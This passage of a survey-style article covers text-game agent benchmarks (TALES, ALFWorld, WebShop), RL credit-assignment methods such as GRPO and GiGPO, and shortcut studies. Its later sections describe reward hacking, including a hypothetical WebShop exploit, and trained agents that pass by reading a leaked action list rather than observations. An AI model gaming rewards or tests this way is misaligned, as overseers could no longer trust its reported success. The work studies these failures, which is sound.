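| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 94.7 | 100 | 95.2 | 16.9 | 61.3 |
| o3 | 100 | 91.9 | 88.3 | 93.0 | 15.7 | 58.7 |
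| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | – | 24.9 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | – | – | 20.0 | – |
| Walkthrough | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58.2 | 81.5 |

The overall score gives every task equal weight, so it depends heavily on the mix of games. A model that completed everything outside Jericho and earned no points in Jericho would still score 55.7. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.2, only 8.5 points higher, although it earned almost a quarter of the points in Jericho's human-written games. For the strongest models, the separate columns are more informative than the total.

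Even a uniform harness can suit some models better than others. TALES passes a model's reply to the game exactly as written. Claude models released after Opus 4.6 often wrote a command and then continued with an imagined game, including the game's replies. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.8 on Jericho, this happened in 478 of 1,100 responses, and the model averaged 5.3 on comparable attempts, compared with 38.9 when it submitted commands through a separate tool. Plain-text scores for these models would reflect this habit more than their ability to play, so Cui and colleagues use the tool for them. Claude Opus 5.5 no longer needs it.

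TALES also counts how often an agent makes the mistake of repeating a command the game has rejected or trying to use something that isn't there, such as an object left in another room. The top ten models average between 4.4 and 9.5 such mistakes per game, while the median over all configurations is 32. These counts help explain a low score, but they don't cover poor planning. Poor planning is hard to detect automatically because an agent that wanders without progress may be wasting steps or sensibly exploring an unfamiliar place.

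### Saturation and the step budget

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Eight of the top ten models in TALES score 100 on TextWorld, and eight do on ALFWorld. ScienceWorld is nearly saturated. The top ten all score between 90 and 97 on it, and Claude Fable 5, which is first overall, ranks below Claude Opus 4.7 there.

A perfect score does not prove that an agent never fails, especially on a small test. An agent with a true success rate of 78% would complete all 12 games in a random sample about one time in 20. The ALFWorld scores in TALES are good evidence that the top models can do ALFWorld's household chores, but they cannot show which model is most reliable.

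Small gains on saturated benchmarks can look large if a paper reports them as a reduction in failures. With the larger Qwen2.5 model, MCGPO raised ALFWorld success from 94.8% to 96.3%, which the paper describes as removing about 28% of the remaining failures. On 128 tasks, that is about two fewer failures.

Jericho is far from saturated at 100 steps, but its scores are low partly because many of its games are too long to finish in that many steps. Even the walkthroughs earn only 58.2, and GPT-6 Astra's 24.9 is about 43% of that. Cui and colleagues still divide by each game's full score so that results with different step budgets remain comparable. They also note that a walkthrough doesn't set an upper limit, since a different route might collect more points early on.

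They gave the two newest models in the table 500 steps per game:

| | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 |
| Walkthrough | 58.2 | 95.8 |

GPT-6 Astra's score more than doubled, reaching 70% of what the walkthroughs earned. A lack of steps doesn't fully explain the remaining gap, because in 21 games a walkthrough earns the maximum score within 500 steps and none of the model's five attempts does. Part of the model's score comes from following remembered walkthroughs, so the increase doesn't measure problem-solving alone.

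Extra steps help only an agent that is still making progress. In one game of *Zork*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 40 points by step 71 and spent the rest of its 100 steps revisiting rooms and retrying things that hadn't worked. When Cui and colleagues gave seven models 300 steps instead of 100, the largest gain on Jericho was 16.4 points. Models that often repeated failed commands in the easier games tended to gain the least. This pattern is tentative, with only seven models and one run each, but plausible, since an agent stuck in a loop at step 100 will probably still be in it at step 300.

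## Training language models on ALFWorld and WebShop

The earliest language-model agents on these benchmarks relied on prompting alone. ReAct, from 2022, has the model write out reasoning before each command. Reflexion, from 2023, also gives it notes on its earlier failures. In May 2025, Feng and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, completed 14.8% of ALFWorld games with a plain prompt, 31.2% with ReAct and 42.7% with Reflexion. On WebShop, the rates were 7.8%, 19.5% and 28.8%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both much larger, completed 48.0% and 60.3% of the ALFWorld games. These figures are now out of date, since the strongest models in TALES complete every ALFWorld game they play.

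Later work increasingly changed the model itself, either by fine-tuning it on expert trajectories (the imitation learning described earlier) or by reinforcement learning. Early reinforcement learning methods were cumbersome. ArCHer and Agent Q, both from 2024, trained agents on WebShop with an extra value network or a compute-intensive tree search. In 2025, researchers turned to simpler methods that compare several attempts at the same task. RAGEN, from April 2025, joined all the observations, reasoning and commands of an attempt into one text, which becomes unwieldy when an episode runs to 50 steps. Feng and colleagues instead made each step a separate training example with a short history. They released their code as *verl-agent*, and many later papers use its settings.

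### The common setup

At each step, the model reads a prompt that contains the task, the number of steps taken, the last two observations and commands, the current observation and a list of admissible actions. It must reason in writing and then choose an action from the list, putting tags around each part so that the harness can find the command. In one example from Feng and colleagues, the task is to clean a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The agent has just reached a dining table with no mug on it. The list has more than 30 commands, most of which would send the agent somewhere else or make it pick up something irrelevant.

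In ALFWorld this list is privileged information, so these agents play an easier version of the game than the models in TALES do.

| Setting | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Step budget | 50 | 15 |
| Reward for success / failure | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| Penalty for an invalid action | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Attempts per update | 16 tasks × 8 attempts | 16 tasks × 8 attempts |
| Updates | 150 | 150 |
| Longest prompt, in tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 |
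| Longest reply, in tokens | 512 | 512 |

WebShop's own reward gives credit for a partial match, but in this setup a purchase that would score 0.75 earns nothing. This removes the incentive to buy a nearly right product, which may have made WebShop's first trained agent greedy. Papers still report the task score, although the agent was not trained to raise it. Some researchers keep the original reward for training.

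Most studies train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. One run consists of 150 updates of 128 episodes each, or 19,200 episodes in total. Feng and colleagues measured about 363 seconds per update for the smaller model on ALFWorld, or about 15 hours per run on two Nvidia H100 processors. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (November 2026) still trains Qwen2.5-1.5B for 150 updates, each on 16 groups of eight episodes.

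### How GRPO learns from a group of attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems, is the usual baseline. The model attempts the same task eight times from the same starting state. Each attempt *i* earns a total reward *R*ᵢ, and its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. Ignoring penalties, the rewards are two tens and six zeros, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 4.33. The advantage is (10 − 2.5) / 4.33 = +1.73 for each success and (0 − 2.5) / 4.33 = −0.58 for each failure. Training then makes every command in the successful attempts more likely and every command in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

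| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both have a large effect on the model. Feng and colleagues warn that dividing by the standard deviation can give very hard and very easy tasks too much influence. When they left the division out, WebShop success improved slightly and overall ALFWorld success changed little.

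Implementations differ from the textbook calculation. *SGR-OPSD* (2026) takes the mean and standard deviation over individual steps, so longer attempts count more. If the two successes took 10 steps each, the six failures took 50 each, and every step carried its attempt's reward, the advantages would be about +3.87 for successes and −0.26 for failures, instead of +1.73 and −0.58.

The update itself includes a brake. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The algorithm maximises the average of

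min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*),

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a common value, raising the probability of a good action to more than 1.2 times its old level brings no further benefit. A second term penalises the policy for drifting far from the original model.

GRPO replaced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward from each situation. GRPO drops the critic, which saves memory and computation. In Feng and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, GRPO scored higher than PPO with the smaller model (72.8% to 54.4%) but lower with the larger one (77.6% to 80.4%).

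Because GRPO has no critic, it compares every step against the same number, the average result from the start of the task. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this is exact when the model gives a single answer but biased when the agent's chances of success change during the task. An agent standing at the bathtub with a clean cloth is almost certain to succeed, whatever its chances were at the start, yet GRPO still gives its last command the full +1.73. It gives the same amount to opening a drawer that turned out to be irrelevant, and in a failed attempt it penalises even the sensible steps.

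### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight succeed, but then, as *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) points out, the group at least contains successful behaviour. A group of failures gives the model nothing to reinforce. (Penalties for invalid actions can create small differences within such a group, but from these the model learns only to write valid commands.)

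This is normal early in training. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model completes 4.1% of ALFWorld games. If every game were equally hard, all eight attempts at a game would fail about 72% of the time (0.959⁸). The true share is higher because games differ in difficulty. The failed groups also weaken what the model learns from the others. *Selective Rollout* (2026) notes that the update averages over all attempts in the batch, so if half have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without them.

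### How GiGPO compares single steps

Feng and colleagues designed Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) to assign credit to individual steps without a critic or extra attempts. It relies on the agent repeatedly returning to the same places across eight attempts at one task. After the attempts finish, the algorithm groups the steps where the agent saw the same observation and compares the actions it took.

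Each of these steps gets a discounted return, the reward that followed it multiplied by 0.95 for every step in between. Feng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a WebShop results page. In one attempt the agent opens a wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In another it moves to the next page of results and never finds a match. With one step for each click, the numbers come out as follows:

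| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the right product | 10 × 0.95 = 9.50 | +0.81 |
| Open the wrong product | 10 × 0.95³ = 8.57 | +0.60 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −1.41 |

GiGPO applies the same formula as before to these three returns to get the step advantage, then adds it to the advantage of the whole attempt. GRPO would have given both product clicks the same advantage, whereas GiGPO gives the click on the right product a higher one. The click on the wrong product still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from the mistake. A larger group in which other attempts opened that product and failed would correct this.

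The method depends on the same observations recurring within a group of attempts. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the observations in a group occurred at least twice, often because an unskilled agent kept returning to the same situations. Late in training, most comparison groups held six to eight steps, about one per attempt, because the agent had begun to act consistently. The extra calculation took 0.54 of the 363 seconds required for each update.

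With the smaller model, GiGPO had a success rate of 86.7% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO, and 65.0% on WebShop, compared with 56.8%. Removing either the step advantage or the whole-attempt advantage lowered performance considerably.

### Same observation, different history

GiGPO matches situations by their observations, but two situations with the same text may differ in how close the agent is to success. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* describes an agent that visits the same countertop empty-handed twice, once before and once after moving one of the objects it needs. The agent is closer to success on the second visit whatever it does next, so comparing actions from the two visits gives the later action credit for earlier progress.

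*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called HGPO, which places each step in several groups. The first group contains steps with the same current observation, the next contains only those that also share the previous observation, and so on. With two steps of history, the groups get weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the closest matches count most. Stricter matching makes comparisons fairer but leaves fewer of them. In ALFWorld, 97% of steps had a match on the current observation, but only 52% had one that also shared the previous two.

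The evidence that history matching helps is stronger for ALFWorld than for WebShop. Removing it lowered the smaller model's success rate in unseen ALFWorld rooms from 90.2% to 85.2%. On WebShop, however, all three altered versions of HGPO that He and colleagues tested with two steps of history beat the full method's 71.5%, scoring 73.2%, 74.0% and 76.8%.

He and colleagues got a larger gain from a simpler change, letting the model read four past steps instead of two. This raised plain GiGPO from 66.5% to 73.2% on WebShop and from 84.8% to 91.5% in unseen ALFWorld rooms, so GiGPO with four steps of history beat HGPO with two. Comparisons between papers that use different history lengths therefore don't isolate the effect of the training method.

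Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use the steps that strict matching leaves out. In their training runs, 44.5% of ALFWorld steps and 33.7% of WebShop steps had no useful comparison. Their method, ProGPO, partly replaces a critic by estimating the value of a situation as the average return of all the steps that passed through it. It then credits an action with the value after it minus the value before. If attempts that reach the sink with a mug average 6 and attempts that have only picked up the mug average 4, walking to the sink earns a credit of 2 before scaling.

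*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure in its method, G2PO. The method joins all eight attempts into one graph, where observations are points and actions are the links between them. It then compares each action's gain in value with those of all the other actions in the graph. An action that makes a decisive advance therefore gets more credit than one that is merely the best option at an unimportant moment.

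### Learning from groups that only fail

None of these comparisons helps when every attempt fails. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai et al., 2026) proposes CovGPO for this case. CovGPO scores each failed attempt by coverage, the share of its steps that led to an observation the agent had not yet seen in that attempt. An agent that saw something new on 30 of its 50 steps scores 0.6, and one that mostly repeated a rejected command might score 0.2.

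CovGPO turns these scores into advantages as GRPO does, then multiplies them by 0.3. If four failed attempts scored 0.6 and four scored 0.2, their advantages would be +0.3 and −0.3. Once any attempt earns a reward, the method ignores coverage and uses the ordinary advantages, because a short, efficient success may visit fewer new places than a long failure. When Yang, Cai and colleagues applied the coverage reward all the time, GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld was 68.3%, compared with 72.8% without any coverage reward.

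Adding the method to GiGPO raised the smaller model's success rate from 86.7% to 92.2% on ALFWorld and from 65.0% to 72.4% on WebShop. The gain was small for the larger model with HGPO, which rarely fails eight times in a row. On ALFWorld, replacing the coverage scores with random ones gave 83.6% success, and shuffling the coverage scores among the attempts gave 78.1%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having a nonzero signal.

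Coverage rewards exploration but is a poor guide to how close an attempt came to success. Yang, Cai and colleagues took 246 pairs of failed attempts, restored each attempt to its final state and let the agent continue for 25 steps. The higher-coverage attempts then succeeded 11 times and the lower-coverage attempts 8 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method is also sensitive to its multiplier. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered ALFWorld success to 78.3%, worse than GiGPO alone, so the paper's description of 0.3 as a robust default is hard to accept.

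Failed attempts also show what each command did. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this information by periodically training the model to predict the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. This prediction is equally informative whether or not the attempt succeeded. Adding this training to GRPO raised the smaller model's success rate from 56.8% to 66.2% on WebShop and from 72.8% to 76.4% on ALFWorld.

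### Methods that need rules for each environment

MCGPO, the method in *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, compares actions only when the observation and the progress on a task checklist both match. It forms a preference between two actions only if the other attempts include evidence about both. For WebShop, the checklist comes from the program that scores purchases and includes which attributes, options and price limits the current product satisfies. The agent never reads this information, but training uses it. The GraphGPO baseline in the main comparison does not use it, so some of MCGPO's gain may come from better information rather than a better way of comparing actions.

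*BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) pools experience from different tasks. Hand-written rules translate specific commands into general ones, so picking up a mug in one game and a plate in another can both count as "acquire the target object". This gives the algorithm many more examples of each decision than eight attempts could. Unlike GRPO and GiGPO, BLPO requires someone to write these rules for each new environment.

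### Results and their baselines

The table gives success rates in percent for the two Qwen2.5 models. If a paper reports the two ALFWorld splits separately, the table gives the figures for games in familiar rooms. The last column shows where each paper got its figures for competing reinforcement-learning methods.

| Method | Source and date | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | Baselines |
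|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Feng and colleagues, May 2025 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 | Own runs |
| GiGPO | Feng and colleagues, May 2025 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 | Own runs |
| HGPO, two steps of history | He and colleagues, February 2026 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 71.5 | 78.5 | Partly copied |
| HGPO, four steps of history | He and colleagues, February 2026 | 94.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 79.3 | Partly copied |
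| G2PO | Wang, Song and colleagues, June 2026 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 71.2 | 78.3 | Match Feng and colleagues' figures |
| ProGPO | Fan and Liu, July 2026 | 90.1 | – | 71.5 | – | GRPO, GiGPO and HGPO rerun |
| HGPO with CovGPO | Yang, Cai and colleagues, July 2026 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 79.7 | Match earlier papers' figures |
| MCGPO | *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, October 2026 | 93.65 | 96.30 | 78.13 | 81.20 | GraphGPO rerun, others copied |
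| BLPO | Chen, Tao and colleagues, November 2026 | 94.0 | 97.1 | 74.0 | 79.4 | Copied from He and colleagues |

The table is not a ranking, because differences of a point or two are within the sampling error described earlier and the conditions vary. MCGPO used 250 training updates, while GiGPO used 150. He et al. and Fan and Liu both allowed 30 steps on WebShop instead of 15.

Reruns show how misleading baseline scores copied from other papers can be. When Fan and Liu trained HGPO themselves with the smaller model, it reached 87.8% on ALFWorld, five points below its published 92.8%. On WebShop it reached 65.6%, less than the 67.6% they got from GiGPO, the method HGPO was meant to improve on. ProGPO's 90.1% on ALFWorld was the best result in their own runs, although it is lower than HGPO's published score.

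The length of training also affects how methods compare. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter model for 500 updates and tested it on 128 unseen ALFWorld games. The success rate was 69.8% after 150 updates, 87.4% after 460 and 81.1% after all 500. GRPO trailed GiGPO by 23.4 points at 150 updates, but by only 10.3 points when the paper compared each method at its validation peak. A comparison that stops at 150 updates therefore mostly measures how fast a method learns, and can understate GRPO's capability.

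Some recent papers handle this more carefully. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) lists published baselines only as context and trains its own GRPO agent with the same model, tasks and seeds. *TSBPO* (2026) chooses in advance which version of the agent to test, then runs it ten times on each of ALFWorld's 274 test games. The agent succeeds in 97.8% of runs in seen rooms and 96.6% in unseen ones. TSBPO's 81.1% on WebShop comes from the reduced shop with 1,000 products. In contrast, *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) copies its baselines, and its reported spread comes from three tests of a single trained agent, so it leaves out random variation between training runs.

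Many papers also compare their small trained models with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2026, Chen, Tao and colleagues listed the same ALFWorld figures for these two models that Feng and colleagues had published 18 months earlier. Beating these figures does not show that a small trained model beats a current large one. Wang, Song and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-397B, which completed 71.9% of ALFWorld games without training on them. It completed 96.6% of the simple pick-and-place games but none that involve heating, probably because it used ALFWorld's "heat" command incorrectly.

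On WebShop, the large models' scores are oddly low. GPT-4o had a success rate of 23.7% and a task score of 31.8 out of 100, so its failed episodes averaged only about 11. The fixed rule that buys the first search result averages about 40 when it fails. GPT-4o must often have finished without buying anything or bought the wrong type of product. Part of a small model's gain from training may come from learning to complete a purchase within 15 steps.

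### A test bench for credit assignment

ALFWorld and WebShop make credit assignment easy to study. The simulator can start eight attempts from the same state. Identical situations produce identical text, so an algorithm can find them by comparing strings. Researchers can restore an old state and see what would have happened next, as Yang, Cai and colleagues did with their failed attempts. A run takes about 15 hours on two processors, so a small research group can repeat it with several seeds or remove one part of a method at a time.

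The best-supported result from this work is that comparing individual steps helps. GiGPO beat GRPO by 13.9 points on ALFWorld in Feng and colleagues' runs with the smaller model, by 9.7 points in Fan and Liu's, and by at least 10 points at every stage that *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* tested with the larger one. The evidence that any particular successor improves on GiGPO is much weaker.

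The same features may exaggerate the benefit. Wang, Song and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps by writing Python code and the replies are more complex. GRPO succeeded on 24.8% of tasks, GiGPO on 25.7% and G2PO on 27.6%. G2PO's advantage over GRPO was therefore 2.8 points, compared with 22.2 points on ALFWorld with the smallest model. One likely reason for the smaller advantage is that exact repetitions are rarer in AppWorld. Feng and colleagues had anticipated this problem and suggested grouping similar situations instead of identical ones.

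## Shortcuts: success without reading the environment

A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without the ability that a benchmark's designers want to measure. Yuan and colleagues designed Coin Collector to test exploration, but their wall-following agent took a shortcut that relied on the mazes having no loops.

Reward hacking exploits an error in the reward and leaves the task undone. For example, Yang's revised scoring for WebShop could match "blue" the colour with "blue" the mood, so an agent could in principle earn credit for a blue shirt by buying a white one with a slogan about feeling blue. The Coin Collector agent's shortcut was different because the agent did fetch the coin. The agent also solved games it had never played, so it wasn't overfitting to known tasks. Its rule also differed from a sound heuristic, such as looking for an egg in the fridge first, which keeps working outside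 the benchmark.

These labels can overlap, and which ones apply depends on the purpose of the test. An agent that memorises one adventure game is overfitting to it, and is also taking a shortcut if the test was meant to measure whether it understands language.

A high success rate is evidence that an agent pays attention to its surroundings only if the task requires observation. Researchers often assume that it does, but this assumption may be false. One way to check it is to write a program that observes as little as possible and see how well it performs. Another is to alter the text that a trained agent receives and see whether its behaviour changes.

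### Jericho with the words replaced by codes

Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, tested whether DRRN, the strongest agent in Jericho's first results, needed to understand the games' language. They replaced every observation and command with a code. In *Zork*, the description of a living room with a rug and a trophy case became 0x6fc, and "move rug" became 0x3a04. The agent's network received a random vector generated from each code. The same text always gave the same vector, but texts that differed by one word gave unrelated vectors.

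The researchers trained the agent on 12 Jericho games, three times on each, and averaged the normalised scores. The table also includes an agent that saw real commands but only the name of the current room.

| What the agent received | Final score | Best score seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | .21 | .38 |
| Codes | .25 | .39 |
| Room name and real commands | .12 | .35 |

A person could hardly play a game written in codes, but DRRN scored at least as well with codes as with text. Its apparent gain from codes comes mostly from one game, *Pentari*, where it averaged 51.9 points with codes and 26.5 with text. Without *Pentari*, both versions average about .20, so the codes probably gave no advantage.

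The experimental setup made this possible. The random seed was fixed, so DRRN could repeat whatever had worked when it trained on the same game, and Jericho supplied a short list of valid actions at each step. The agent only had to remember which action had led to points in each situation, so a code that identified the situation worked as well as a paragraph describing it.

DRRN still needed its observations. Given only the room name, it could not tell whether it had already moved the rug in the living room. Its best scores show that it came across good sequences of commands about as often as before, but it could not repeat them reliably. DRRN was therefore using the text to tell situations apart and ignoring what the text meant.

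When the random seed varied between episodes, the text and code versions still both averaged about 17%, in one run per game. Meaning did seem to matter when the game changed. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht trained another version of DRRN to work out each command from the observations before and after it. They kept the language component it had learned on *Zork I* and retrained the rest on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps. This agent scored about 1 point out of 7, compared with 0.3 for the version with codes. The result covers only one pair of games, but it fits the explanation, because codes memorised in one game are useless in another.

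They recommended testing agents on unseen games and making them write commands without a list of admissible actions. ALFWorld's test games are new to the agent, but most recent training on ALFWorld supplies such a list.

### A script that solves ALFWorld

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a script called Patrol to find out how much observation ALFWorld requires. Patrol contains no language model. It counts how often each type of object appears in each type of receptacle in the training games. In a test game, it visits the receptacles in order of those frequencies, opens any that are closed, and checks only whether the target object is there. Once it finds the target, it follows a fixed procedure for the task type.

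To clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet, for example, Patrol visits cabinets 6, 5 and 4. It finds a bowl in cabinet 4, takes it, cleans it and puts it away, finishing in ten steps.

Patrol completed all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average, and 138 of the 140 seen games. ALFWorld's own rule-based expert, which can read the simulator's internal state, completed 90.3% of the unseen games and 83.6% of the seen games. In one of Patrol's two failures, the ladle was on a dining table that came after 27 cabinets in the search order. In the other, the game did not let the script walk to a desk because it was already standing at a drawer in the same place.

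Chen and Chen call this an open-loop solution, meaning one that works without feedback. That is a slight exaggeration, because Patrol has to recognise the target. The script also contains a good deal of knowledge about the six task types. But it never has to check whether a command worked, and its search order doesn't depend on anything it sees. A perfect score on ALFWorld therefore shows that an agent can recognise an object and follow a routine, but not that it can keep track of a changing room.

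Patrol's search order by itself looks more like a heuristic than a shortcut, since people also look for bowls in cabinets. ALFWorld's expert also searches in the order given by a table of usual locations, according to *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026). The heuristic is sound to the extent that other homes follow the same pattern. Kumar and colleagues changed how ALFWorld distributes objects and found that untrained agents did worse. A script built on fixed frequencies would probably do worse too.

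The list of admissible actions provides a clearer shortcut. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this list contains only commands whose preconditions hold. For example, "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" can appear only when the agent is at cabinet 4 and the bowl is accessible. A second version of Patrol ignored the observations and looked for the target's name in the list. It also completed every unseen game, and 97.1% of the seen ones.

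Chen and Chen then added false entries so that at every receptacle the list included taking the target, whether or not it was there. The version that used the list fell to 18.7% on the unseen games, while the version that used the observations stayed at 100%. The visual version of ALFWorld has a similar problem because it supplies a written description with each image, so an agent can ignore the image. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) follows earlier work in removing the text for this reason.

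### Which input trained agents use

A script can show what a benchmark requires but not what a trained agent does, so Chen and Chen developed LOOKOUT, a set of tests that alter an agent's input and measure the effect. They applied it to two untrained Qwen2.5 models and four publicly released agents that other researchers had trained from them. All six received the usual prompt with two steps of history and an action list.

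The table gives success rates on the 134 unseen games. In the "empty" test, the prompt contained no observations but kept the true action list. The "decoy" test added the false "take" commands to the list, and "both" combined the two changes.

| Agent | Normal | Empty | Decoy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| with PPO | 50.7% | 25.4% | 42.5% | 9.7% |
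| with GRPO | 60.5% | 18.7% | 49.3% | 6.7% |
| with GiGPO | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% |
| with GiGPO | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% |

GiGPO-7B, a 7-billion-parameter agent, completed 100 of the 134 games without a single observation, which its normal score of 91.8% does not show. It could do this because the true list still revealed where the target was.

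The low score in the "both" test is harder to interpret. Emptying the observations lowered this agent's score by 17.2 points and the decoy list lowered it by 8.2, so if the two effects added up, it would have scored about 66%. It scored 23.9%, which suggests that it normally uses either source to make up for the other. But with both sources damaged, even a careful agent could locate the target only by trying to take it and seeing the result. The test therefore shows that the two sources are interchangeable, but gives little evidence of how well the agent uses them.

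Agents also differ in how much they rely on observations. Without observations, the GRPO agent kept less than a third of its success, while the GiGPO agent of the same size kept about two-thirds. Chen and Chen tested one released agent for each method, so the difference may come from those particular training runs rather than the algorithms.

To look at individual decisions, they took 1,376 situations from the expert's successful games and edited them in ways that changed the correct action. For example, they added a bowl to an empty cabinet in the observation, in the action list, or in both. The responsiveness to an edit is

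*R* = σ [π(*A* | edited input) − π(*A* | original input)],

where π(*A*) is the probability that the agent chooses one of the actions *A* affected by the edit. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make these actions more likely and −1 if it should make them less likely. If adding the bowl raises the probability of taking it from 0.1 to 0.6, *R* is 0.5. An agent that ignores the edit scores 0.

| Agent | Edited observation | Edited list | Both edited |
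|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| GiGPO, 7 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The smaller agent responded more to the list and the larger one more to the observation. These numbers probably understate how much the agents use observations. The prompt requires them to choose a command from the list, so when a bowl appears only in the observation, the list has no "take bowl" command. An agent that noticed the bowl but followed the prompt would score close to 0.

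Agents can also pick up cues from the wording of commands. If the task mentions a bowl and a cabinet, a command that contains either word is often right. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* separates out the steps where no acceptable command names the task's object or destination. On such search steps in unseen rooms, Jev, the evaluator the paper tests, did worse than random choice (0.40 against 0.51). In seen rooms it did better (0.59 against 0.48), but the uncertainty is too large to be sure of that difference.

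### Failed commands and false hints

Another LOOKOUT test made 30% of accepted manipulations, such as taking or heating an object, fail without changing anything. Chen and Chen call these silent failures, although the game replies "Nothing happens". Patrol fell from 100% to 33.6% on the unseen games because it never checked whether a command had worked. When Chen and Chen added a rule to repeat any command that got this reply, Patrol returned to 100% and needed fewer than two extra steps per game.

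GiGPO-7B coped much better than the original Patrol, with a success rate of 87.3%, but it seldom used the failure message. It repeated the failed command in only 13 of 403 cases. More often it carried on and detected the problem when the next command it needed was missing from the list. This added 7.4 steps per episode. When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens", the agent's next choice barely changed (responsiveness 0.03).

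The agent's failure to retry could mean that it doesn't read the message, but it could also come from training. In the ordinary game, a command on the list always works, and repeating a rejected command straight away never helps, so an agent trained there has no reason to learn to retry. Not retrying is a reasonable adaptation to ALFWorld, but it is a weakness for a household robot, whose gripper may slip.

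The last test added a hint about where to find the target. A true hint raised GiGPO-7B's success rate from 91.8% to 99.3%, and a false one lowered it to 64.9%. The agent went to the named receptacle first in every unseen game. That is sensible, but a wasted visit uses only a step or two of the 50 available, so the large drop suggests that the agent often failed to resume its search.

### Whether altered tests are fair

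LOOKOUT may penalize agents for unfamiliarity with its test conditions, since none of them had seen an empty observation, a false list entry or a random failure during training. Chen and Chen acknowledge this and propose training a comparison agent on altered games. If that agent learned to handle them, the current agents' failures would reflect a lack of practice rather than an inability to perceive.

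Agents trained by reinforcement learning can be fragile for reasons unrelated to what they observe. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed 20% of the channels in the model's feed-forward layers, the agent's performance on WebShop nearly collapsed, although the shop had not changed. A drop in performance after any single alteration is therefore weak evidence about what the agent was reading.

Success that continues after an alteration is much better evidence than a drop in score. GiGPO-7B still completed three-quarters of the games without observations, which unfamiliarity can't explain, although it might explain the 17-point drop. The objection also doesn't apply to Patrol's results, because Patrol achieved them under normal conditions.

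The study has other limits. Chen and Chen ran each agent only once on each game, always taking its most probable output, and the six agents are small by current standards. Agents trained without an action list, or by imitation, might use their input differently. In TALES, the strongest models get no action list and still complete every ALFWorld game they play, so they cannot be relying on this leak.

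### What extra information adds to a score

Cui and colleagues measured how such help affects Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on TextWorld cooking games without training it. Besides the admissible actions, they tested domain information, which a player could learn by playing, such as the general command patterns that the "help" command prints.

With the minimal prompt, the model scored 18%. Adding the admissible actions, as the usual training setup for ALFWorld does, raised this to 39%. Prompts with only the command patterns gave 32%, and two that also included rules, such as "You can only cook meals in the kitchen", gave 28%. The extra rules are unlikely to have hurt, so differences of a few points probably reflect the exact wording or the small number of games. The increase from 18% to 39% is large enough to matter and came from the harness alone.

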